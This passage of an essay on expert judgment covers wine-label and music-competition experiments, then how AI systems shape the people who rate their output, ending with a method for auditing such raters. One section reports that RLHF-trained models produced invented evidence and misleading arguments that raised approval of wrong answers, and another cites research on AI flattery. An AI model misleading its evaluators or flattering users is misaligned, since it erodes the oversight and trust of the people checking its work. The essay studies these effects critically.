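Two of the Bordeaux researchers, Brochet and Morrot, had also tested labels in an earlier experiment. *Influence of the context on the perception of wine* describes how they served the same ordinary Bordeaux to 57 oenology students on two occasions, once as a table wine and once as a grand cru classé, an official rank given to prestigious estates. All the students marked the wine differently on the two occasions, and 52 of them gave it a higher mark when it was presented as a grand cru.

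The label also changed how the students described the wine. Brochet counted the words in their notes:

| Word | With grand cru label | With table wine label |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 12 |
| Balanced | 36 | 19 |
| Complex | 16 | 6 |
| Woody | 28 | 2 |
| Weak | 9 | 27 |
| Fault | 8 | 19 |

"Woody" is the most revealing word because it describes a flavour and isn't necessarily praise. The students would have known that grand cru estates usually age their wine in oak. According to Brochet and Morrot, most students looked for faults in the table wine and for merits in the grand cru. Almost any wine has some of both, so this resembles the effect of attention that Twistel and colleagues propose for colour.

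The students' marks are harder to defend than their behaviour with the dyed wine. Their job was to assess the wine in front of them. They could reasonably expect a grand cru to be good, since it is usually better than a table wine, but a buyer learns nothing new from a mark that simply repeats the label. The experiment had no comparison group of untrained drinkers, so it can't show whether the students' studies had made them more or less likely to follow a label. In a later experiment that Alexander describes, Lewis and colleagues put wines in relabelled bottles. Even people who had completed a wine-tasting course gave judgments that matched the price and prestige of the label, not the wine inside.

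A wine's price can change how much people enjoy it, as well as how they score it. In 2008 Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave volunteers in a brain scanner three wines presented as five, with two of them appearing twice at different prices. A 90-dollar wine, for instance, was also presented as a 10-dollar one. According to Decanter's *Price more important than taste*, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region researchers associate with pleasure, was greater when the wine seemed more expensive. When the volunteers later tasted the wines without prices, they liked the cheapest best.

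These volunteers probably did enjoy the expensive wine. Tom's pleasure in dry wine is real too, and a price tag may briefly produce the kind of pleasure that praise and company produced in him over a year. But the scan can't show that the wine was better, or that the volunteers noticed more in it.

A wine's price would be evidence of its quality if expensive wines tended to taste better. Robin Goldstein and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 6,175 ratings from blind tastings. Alexander reports that ordinary drinkers liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, which gives an untrained drinker no reason to raise a wine's score because of its price. Experts rated a wine about seven points higher on a 100-point scale if it cost ten times as much, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. On that estimate, experts would rate a wine only about two points higher if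 it cost twice as much, so an expert who added ten points because the price was double would be giving price far too much weight.

### What a jury sees, and when it listens

In 2013 Chia-Jung Tsay showed or played professional musicians six-second clips of the three finalists in international music competitions and asked them to identify the winner. They were right 47 per cent of the time with silent video, 26 per cent with sound alone and 30 per cent with video and sound. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Tsay concluded that people rely mainly on what they see when they judge a performance, although most people think that sound should decide a competition.

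The figure for video with sound makes that conclusion doubtful for these musicians. If they had relied on sight, they should have done about as well with video and sound as with silent video. But adding sound lowered their results almost to the level of sound alone, so they were probably listening. Sight may have influenced the original juries, who watched the performances and whose decisions counted as the right answers. But a pianist's gestures may also go with musical qualities that are hard to hear in six seconds, especially when comparing three finalists in a major competition, who are likely to be close in ability.

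In 2018 Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner got the same result with Tsay's clips, but not reliably with other recordings. They concluded that the effect can be replicated but is hard to interpret. A more direct test would pair one pianist's gestures with another's sound, if an experimenter could make the combination convincing.

The order in which musicians play is a clearer case of an irrelevant cue. At the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, 12 finalists play over six evenings, in an order decided by lot. In 1996 Renato Flôres and Victor Ginsburgh showed that finalists who played on the first evening tended to finish lower, and those on the fifth evening higher. Better musicians can't have chosen the later places, so the order must have influenced the jury or the performances.

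Each finalist plays a new concerto written for the competition, and by the fifth evening the jurors have heard it many times. They may like it more just because it has become familiar, as with the slides in Cutting's lectures, or they may have learned what to listen for. Either change would help later finalists for reasons unrelated to their playing.

Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours later used the same lottery to study musicians' careers. They found that a higher rank led to greater success even when the rank was due to a lucky place in the playing order. A winner's later fame is therefore a poor independent check on the jury's verdict, because the verdict helped to produce it.

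Violinists have a similar difficulty with famous instruments. In 2012 Claudia Fritz and colleagues asked 21 experienced violinists to compare three new violins with two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri, two celebrated Italian makers. The players wore dark goggles in a dim room. They liked one of the new violins best and one of the Stradivaris least, and most could not tell whether their favourite was old or new. In a second trial, published in 2014, six of ten leading soloists preferred a new violin to an old Italian one for a concert tour.

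These trials show that players who can't see the instrument don't consistently favour old Italian violins. They don't measure how much the name Stradivari changes a player's verdict, since nobody played the same violin under two names. The trials also used only a few instruments, and soloists might discover some merits only after months of playing.

### Who wrote it?

Haverals and Martin (2026) did swap the names in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. The French writer Raymond Queneau told one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and the researchers took 30 of these in English translation. They had GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version fitted each style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed ones. The table gives the share of choices that went to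 GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models favoured the human label more than people did on average. That label also named Queneau, a celebrated author, so part of the effect on people could be due to his fame. Plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", had a similar effect on the models but were not tested on people.

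One exercise could be checked against a fixed rule, because the text was meant to be a lipogram, written without the letter "e". The translation of Queneau never used the letter, while GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose the faulty version 29 per cent of the time when it was correctly labelled, but 64 per cent when it was labelled as human. One model praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative". People chose the faulty version less often when they thought it was Queneau's, 18 per cent of the time compared with 39. With just over 30 people in each group, that fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the famous name made them more lenient.

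The models' explanations changed with the labels too. In a second study, 14 models judged the same pairs of texts with correct labels and then with reversed ones, and explained each choice. When both of a model's explanations discussed how well the texts followed the rules of a style, the second favoured a different text from the first in 30 per cent of cases. When both discussed clarity, this happened in only 9 per cent. Some of the switches may just be inconsistency, since the models in the first study did not always repeat a choice even when nothing had changed. But a judge's reasons are weak evidence that the judge has ignored a label, since Ines could also give a fluent account of the oak in a wine that she believed was a grand cru.

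Unlabelled works can still carry a cue if judges supply the labels themselves. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, was by a human. Participants said a human had made their favourite picture 77 per cent of the time, while other people said so of the same pictures 55 per cent of the time. The difference was much the same whether the favourite was by a human or by AI. Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a human had made it.

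People may have liked a picture more because they thought a human had made it, or thought a human had made it because they liked it. The test can't show which, because participants chose a favourite only after judging who had made each picture. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people rated poems before guessing the author. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance of calling a poem human. This order doesn't show whether liking came first either, because readers could have suspected who wrote a poem while reading it.

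### Deciding whether a cue is irrelevant

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on what the judge has to assess. A wine's colour is not part of its smell, but it is part of the pleasure of drinking it, and a competition can reasonably give marks for it. A pianist's gestures are irrelevant to a recording but arguably part of a concert. Experimenters should therefore tell judges exactly what to assess before concluding that a cue has misled them.

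A cue such as price may be evidence of a wine's quality even though it isn't part of that quality. Researchers can test this by checking whether the cue predicts the scores judges give when they can't see it, as Goldstein and colleagues did for price. Even a cue that predicts quality can be given too much weight or counted twice. If Ines adds two points for a high price and a buyer also allows for the price, the buyer will overestimate the wine. A panel's scores are more useful to buyers if they depend only on what is in the glass.

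This complicates the use of cues to identify trained taste. A trained judge should resist an uninformative cue, such as the order in which musicians perform. But if a cue is usually informative, training may teach people to rely on it, and a beginner who hasn't learned the connection will be harder to fool. Being misled by dyed wine is therefore poor evidence that an expert's preference is merely conditioned, though being misled by a randomly chosen price is better evidence.

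Asking judges to ignore a cue is an unreliable way to test them. Parr and colleagues describe an experiment by Jennifer Stillman in which colour influenced tasters of fruit-flavoured drinks even though they knew it might not match the flavour. Asking the fingerprint examiners to ignore the Madrid story didn't work for most of them either. Brochet and Morrot concluded that tasters can't separate what they smell and taste from the rest of their impression of a wine. If so, judges who sincerely try to ignore a label may fail or overcorrect. If a famous label adds two points to Ines's impression of a wine and she subtracts three to be fair, the label has lowered her score by a point.

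Hiding the cue works better, but judges can guess what they can't see, as Nguyen and Durner's experts apparently did with the oaked Chardonnays. Swapping cues controls what judges believe and gives a larger contrast. Haverals and Martin found a difference of 13.7 points among people by swapping labels, but would have found 7.5 points if they had only compared correct labels with no labels.

Swapping the labels exposed Tom because he judged only by the label. When a judge uses both the label and the wine, a swap can also measure how much each affects the score. Suppose such a judge gives one wine 16 points with an expensive label and 14 with a cheap one, and gives another wine 13 and 11 with the same labels. Changing the wine changes this judge's score by three points, and changing the label changes it by two.

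Swapped colours and labels have to be believable. If a combination seems odd, as the dyed rosé may have, judges could mark it down for that reason alone. They may also argue that they had good reason to trust a price label, since expensive wines are often better. An experimenter could rule out this defence by drawing the price tags from a hat in front of them. If a judge's scores still rise with the price, he can't say he took the price as evidence of quality.

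## What AI systems do to the people who judge their output

A price tag can change how a person rates one glass of wine, but months of working with an AI system might change the standards a person applies to everything they judge, including the system's own work. An AI-shaped evaluator is a person or model whose standards come partly from the AI system whose output they are judging.

Suppose Ines and Tom draft their wine club's newsletter with the same chatbot. After a year, both prefer the chatbot's latest tasting notes to its early ones. Ines may have learned what makes a tasting note clear, while Tom may have read so many of the chatbot's notes that any other kind now sounds odd to him.

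Two other things can look like a lasting change in the evaluator. People may copy an AI's suggestion while they can see it, as they might follow a label, and return to their old standards when it disappears. The system may also start producing work that is harder to judge, so verdicts get worse even though the evaluators haven't changed.

### Readers who learned to recognise AI prose

Using chatbots may sharpen at least one kind of discrimination, the ability to tell AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to do this with 300 short non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half from the same headlines. Five participants often used AI models for tasks such as editing and copywriting. Four others, who judged only the first 60 articles,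 never used them or didn't use them for writing. The participants received no training and didn't learn which answers were right.

On those 60 articles, the frequent users correctly identified 93 per cent of the AI-written articles and mistook about 3 per cent of the human ones for AI. The others identified 57 per cent and mistook about 52 per cent. These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 3.3 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others. The others were nearly as confident in their answers as the frequent users. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once.

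The frequent users knew which words AI models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others took any fancy word as a sign of AI. The others also expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, but human writers make more.

As with other perceptual learning, the skill did not always transfer. One participant caught 97 per cent of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and mistook no human articles for AI output. With articles by Anthropic's Claude, which this participant had never used, the detection rate fell to 80 per cent, and the participant also mistook 30 per cent of the human articles for AI output. Another participant caught only five of 30 articles by a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers had told the model to disguise its style. All these models date from 2024, so the same people might do worse with current ones, or need new clues.

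A study of nine people can't show that using chatbots produced the skill. Russell and colleagues first found one person who edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, which is better evidence than picking out the best scorers afterwards. But people who edit for a living may have been careful readers before they ever used a chatbot. Comparing them with editors who avoid chatbots would help separate the two explanations.

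If many heavy users can recognise a chatbot's prose, blind judging is weaker. If Ines recognises it nine times in ten, removing the chatbot's name from a text hides little from her. Reversing the labels in Haverals and Martin's experiment shifted people's choices by about 14 percentage points, and an evaluator who can work out the label may be influenced in the same way.

### Detection after AI assistance

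People who rely on an AI to notice things might stop noticing them without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious patches on the screen during the examination. A pathologist can check whether a growth is an adenoma, so the doctor's findings can be verified independently.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though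 its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. The season changed, and the mix of patients may have changed too. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between patients could have remained. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

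A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. This is a rougher measure than the share with confirmed adenomas.

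| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while it was switched on. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp were almost exactly what they had been before, so there is little sign that these doctors gained or lost skill.

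Timing may explain why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors in Budzyń's study were still using AI with some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. That would be less reassuring for evaluators of AI output, because many of them use such systems every day and so are more like the Polish doctors.

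The results are also compatible with a small lasting loss. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by up to 24 per cent or risen by up to 12 per cent. The Polish estimate was a fall of 31 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 47 per cent. A true fall of 15 or 20 per cent would fit both ranges. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, too few to show much.

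Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not decline. Those who already had high rates improved, while the others stayed much the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years of ordinary practice should make doctors better, and this could hide some loss from relying on AI.

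Judging prose is different from finding polyps, but a similar loss of skill is possible. If Tom lets the chatbot pick out the weak sentences in every draft, he may stop looking for them. He would also be less likely to notice the loss, because no one can confirm that a sentence is weak the way a pathologist can confirm a polyp.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied people judging output that training had made more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, the reward model, to predict such ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

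The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programs, they used two simple tests instead of a reward model. They recruited 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and ten students with programming experience. These evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a story was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was, and they earned more if they decided correctly.

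| Task | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, evaluators' approval of the model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. In the worst case, evaluators judged the answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random. The trained model produced invented evidence that people found convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

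The task had become harder, as a tasting does when the wines are more alike, but the evaluators had not lost any ability. They judged output from the model before and after training without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice. They also spent at least as long on the trained model's work. A longer study might find that evaluators learn to resist such answers or grow used to them.

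In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll question how ordinary the training was. They report that the code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length during training, and that in about 87 per cent of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. When the critics corrected these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original study it had stayed at about 50.

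The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they withheld the story from the specific reward model on purpose, because people with only a few minutes can't check a long text either. The critics did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, and they examined the programming task only briefly. The original result is still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers after a model has trained on a signal that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, since developers would normally let both models see the story.

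For matters of taste, however, there may be no missing information to restore. A reward model that scores poems can read the whole poem, but there is no other text where it could check whether the poem is good. Training on approval for poems can reward only what pleases the raters.

### A repeated control item

Ratings can also rise because the raters have become more generous. If Ines gives the chatbot's tasting notes an average of 6 out of 10 in January and 7 in June, the notes may have improved or her standards may have slipped. An experimenter can check by hiding one unchanged piece of work, called a control item, among the new ones each time. Tasting laboratories use an unchanging reference product in the same way to detect panel drift. If her score for the control rises from 5.0 to 5.8,

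corrected gain = (7 − 6) − (5.8 − 5.0) = 0.2

Most of the apparent improvement would then be due to Ines.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used this method with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher took part twice, typically about three weeks apart, and each time rated six research ideas from an AI system and one written by a human, all related to their own field. The human idea came from a recent paper and was the same both times, but nobody had told the researchers that an idea would return. The researchers scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and also rated it on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity.

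The test-retest reliability of the overall scores for the repeated idea was 0.586, slightly higher than Ashton's average of 0.50 for wine judges. That reliability would limit the accuracy of a single score to a correlation of about 0.77. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before an observer could be confident that the change was more than chance.

The idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. Zhang and colleagues call the result drift, but judges whose scores vary at random could also produce the low reliability without any common change in standards.

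The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave each criterion in their overall scores, and found no significant change. This suggests people who change their minds about an idea may still care about the same qualities. But with 63 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate changes in weight.

Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model judge, a language model used to score outputs, to match the first ratings. They then used it to choose each participant's second set of AI ideas from the same pool of 100. The new sets scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. When the researchers subtracted each participant's change in score on the control, the gain became a loss of about 0.16 points.

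This doesn't prove that the adjustment failed, because the corrected gain could plausibly be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. Each correction depended on a single idea that the participant had rated twice, so it added a lot of random variation. Almost half the ideas in a typical second set had also been in the first, which would hide part of any improvement. Among ideas that appeared only once, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain 0.12, again too small to distinguish from chance.

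The subtraction is also valid only if a participant's standards change equally for every kind of idea. The participants rated the human ideas much higher than the AI's. If reading a dozen weaker ideas made the human one look better by comparison, its score would rise while the scores for AI ideas stayed the same. Subtracting that rise would then cancel out a real improvement.

The study also cannot show that AI caused any change. All the researchers rated AI ideas, so there was no comparison group that rated only human ones. Participants may have become more familiar with the rating scales or read something new about the subject in the meantime.

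If an AI system has shaped an evaluator's taste, an experiment that uses only human work as a control can miss the change. Suppose Tom has grown fond of the chatbot's style. He still gives an old tasting note by a human 5 points, but his score for an old note by the chatbot has risen from 5 to 6. An experimenter who used only the human note as a control would conclude that Tom's standards had not changed, and would mistake the extra point for an improvement in the chatbot's work. Including an old note by the chatbot would reveal the change, but not whether Tom had become fond of the style or had begun to notice merits he used to miss.

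### Agreement that comes from the model

An AI system can also make evaluators agree by giving them all the same suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 paid annotators. In the main experiment, the annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and decided which of 20 labels applied to each. Five people read each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others could see the labels GPT-4 suggested.

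Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40 per cent of the labels on GPT-4's list. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. All five chose the same suggested label only 8 per cent of the time when they worked unaided, but 38 per cent when the screen had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. Because highlighting can raise agreement in this way, unanimity alone is not good evidence of skill.

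Researchers often use such majority verdicts to measure a model's performance. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 when judged against the unaided annotators, but the same labels scored 0.79 when judged against annotators who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. The label for people who based their decisions on data applied to four excerpts according to the unaided annotators, and to 19 according to those who saw suggestions.

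Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident, but did no better on questions that checked their understanding. Some of the change could still be an improvement, because it is easy to overlook one of 20 labels and a suggestion can be a reminder. The experiment shows that people follow a model's suggestions, as the fingerprint examiners followed a colleague's story, but it can't show that the annotators' own standards changed, because they always had the suggestions in front of them.

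*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether an AI system's influence on people's judgements remains when its answer is hidden. In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Half of the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An AI system trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias and answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

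Another 50 people then did the task alongside this system. They gave an answer, saw the system's, and could change their own. Before working with the system, they had answered "sad" 50 per cent of the time. By the last round, 61 per cent of their first answers, given before they saw the system's answer for that group of faces, were "sad". They had picked up much of the system's bias and become more biased than the people whose answers had trained it. When participants worked with other people instead, their bias did not grow.

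Both the system's answers and its reputation seem to have influenced participants. Those who believed the AI was a person became less biased than those who knew it was an AI. People also changed their minds in 33 per cent of disagreements with an AI, compared with 11 per cent of disagreements with another person.

A shared bias of this size affects a panel's verdict more than a single judge's. Suppose a group of faces is exactly balanced, and each of 25 people independently has a 61 per cent chance of calling it sad. Any two of them will agree only about 52 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses, but the majority will say "sad" about 87 per cent of the time. A panel of readers who had all picked up a slight fondness for one chatbot's style could favour it just as reliably, even though their individual verdicts looked varied.

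Working with an AI can also improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they took on about 8 per cent of its bias. In a follow-up with more practice and only the biased algorithm, this rose to about 20 per cent. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the influence was equal. Asking Tom whether the chatbot has changed his standards would therefore be a poor way to find out.

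These tasks had right answers, and participants made many judgments in a short time. Someone who uses a chatbot at work is exposed to its style less intensively but for much longer, and also reads a lot of prose written by people. Any of these differences could make the effect on taste larger or smaller than the effect on judgments of faces and dots.

### How far political persuasion is a guide to taste

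An experiment on political opinion suggests that covert influence can be very weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

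Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside experiments. One reason, according to Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't make people sit through an attempt to persuade them.

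The result should make us cautious about assuming that months of use must change an evaluator's taste. It also shows why a strong effect in a short experiment is a poor guide to daily life. Other parts of the comparison are less convincing. A covert argument about economic policy can occur only when a conversation turns to that subject, which may be rare for many people, whereas a chatbot's style is present in every answer. Someone who asks it ten questions a day for eight weeks will read 560 samples of its prose, even if they never discuss writing.

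Exposure also works differently from argument, so a weak effect of covert argument is little evidence that exposure has a weak effect too. Velez and colleagues tried to move people away from a view they already held and may have had reasons, loyalties and other sources of news to support. Few readers have a settled view on how long a paragraph should be. A few seconds of viewing seem to have shifted the preferences of Cutting's students by nine percentage points, without any argument. Liking for paintings and opinions on policy are not on the same scale, though, so we can't conclude that exposure is nine times as powerful as argument.

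People also ask chatbots for judgments of taste, such as whether a paragraph is any good, and they may not resist the answer much. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

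The answer may also flatter them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), which found that users trusted, preferred and depended on AI models more when the models flattered them. Flattery is an irrelevant cue for judging how well a chatbot writes. It could also condition a preference, since each compliment pairs the chatbot's prose with something pleasant, like the praise Tom heard at the wine club.

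Even so, a large change of taste after an open conversation need not be conditioning. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in debate mainly to how much information it could produce quickly. A chatbot that discusses a tasting note with Ines might point out a vague word or a muddled comparison she had missed, much as Hume's more delicate drinker helps the other notice the metallic taste. If she has learned to see such faults, she should be able to find them in notes the chatbot has never discussed with her, including notes it wrote itself.

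## Auditing evaluators shaped by AI

Suppose a company sells an AI writing assistant and pays 40 people to rate the essays it produces. All of them also use the assistant at work, and Tom is one of them. To find out whether it can still trust their ratings, the company could test them for the four markers and reason as follows:

1. Judges with a cultivated taste discriminate finely, repeat their verdicts, agree with one another and resist irrelevant cues.
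2. Judges with a conditioned preference lack at least one of these markers.
3. These raters show all four.
4. So these raters have a cultivated taste.

The conclusion depends on the second premise, because even if all good judges show the markers, many bad judges could show them too. For wine, the premise is a fair generalisation. Drinkers who picked up their likings in different clubs would probably disagree about a set of similar dry wines, and most could not tell the wines apart. The premise is much less safe when one system has trained every judge.

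### How one system can produce every marker

Suppose the assistant ends nearly every paragraph with a short, emphatic sentence. Tom reads hundreds of these paragraphs a week, and he begins to notice the endings and like them. He can now tell apart two paragraphs that differ only in their endings, which he couldn't do a year ago. When he sees a paragraph again, he gives the same verdict because the ending hasn't changed. His colleagues agree with him because they have read the same assistant and come to like the same thing. He would also choose such a paragraph whatever name was on it. Tom shows all four markers, but he may not notice that the third paragraph of an essay contradicts the first.

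Tom has learned to perceive something, so his preference is not purely conditioned. But he has learned to perceive only a feature that the assistant controls, and he came to like one kind of ending through exposure. Attention weighting may even have made him worse at noticing other things, since nothing in his reading has rewarded him for checking whether paragraphs are consistent.

The four tests also stop providing separate evidence when a single cause can produce all the results. Suppose 60 per cent of cultivated judges pass all four. If only 5 per cent of conditioned judges pass, an observer who started at even odds should be 92 per cent confident that a judge who passes has cultivated taste. If one system has trained everyone and half of the conditioned judges pass, the observer should be only 55 per cent confident.

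### What a failure shows

The first premise has exceptions too. A skilled judge may give inconsistent verdicts over a long series of samples, disagree with colleagues because of a blameless difference in taste, or rely on a cue that is usually informative. Such failures are a good reason to rely less on the judge's verdicts, but they may reveal little about how the judge's taste developed.

A model judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, which can be mistaken for bias towards its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from undeserved. The comparison covered cases where only one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97 per cent of the time. But when its own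 answer was wrong, it still chose it 86 per cent of the time.

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, so the second figure may not show bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours that answer just as often, authorship can't be the reason. They applied this check to four earlier studies and found that uncertainty about hard questions accounted for about 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference on average. In one set of reading questions, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35 per cent probability of being better than a right one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

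The company could use the same kind of comparison with Tom. If he prefers a flawed essay by the assistant to a sound one by a person, the company should also show him an equally flawed essay in another style. If he prefers that essay to the sound one too, he is choosing it because he misses the flaw, not because he is fond of the assistant's style.

### Tests the system can't easily shape

The company needs tests whose results don't depend on what the assistant has taught its raters to like. These tests are most useful if they begin before the raters start using the assistant. If each rater scores a set of essays first, the company can later tell whether someone has improved or was always a careful reader. It can also randomly choose who starts using the assistant now and who starts in six months. The later group then shows how much ratings change through practice or time alone. The study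 of Polish doctors before and after AI software arrived could not show this.

Some essays should return unannounced, including old ones by the assistant and old ones by people. One repeat per rater is enough to check the group but not an individual. With k repeated items, the smallest change that counts as more than chance for one person, 4.4 points in the study by Zhang and colleagues, falls to roughly

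4.4 ÷ √k

Detecting a one-point change in Tom's standards would therefore take about 20 repeats. With 40 raters and one repeat each, an average change of about 0.7 points would be detectable. Zhang and colleagues used only one repeated idea per person because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

Swapping the labels shows how much the assistant's name affects the ratings, but frequent users can often recognise AI prose without a label. The company therefore needs to swap the style as well. An editor can rewrite a person's essay in the assistant's style and one of the assistant's essays in a plain style, keeping the same points in the same order. Someone who doesn't know the test's purpose should check that the editor changed nothing else. If a rater's score rises whenever the assistant's style appears, whatever the essay argues, the rater is responding to the style.

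The raters should also judge writing from outside the system, such as old newspaper columns and essays by unrelated AI models. A new essay by the same assistant isn't a sufficient test, because exposure can also increase liking for unfamiliar things of the same kind. If Tom has learned to spot a muddled argument, he should be able to find one in a column from 1955. Perceptual learning often fails to transfer, however, so a poor result is weaker evidence against trained taste than a good result is for it.

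A comparison panel of experts who have never used the assistant can show how closely skilled readers agree without its help, though their verdicts aren't necessarily correct. The panel also provides some of the social diversity that Miller requires of a consensus. The experts should not know which essays involve AI, because reversing the authorship labels changed many readers' choices in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

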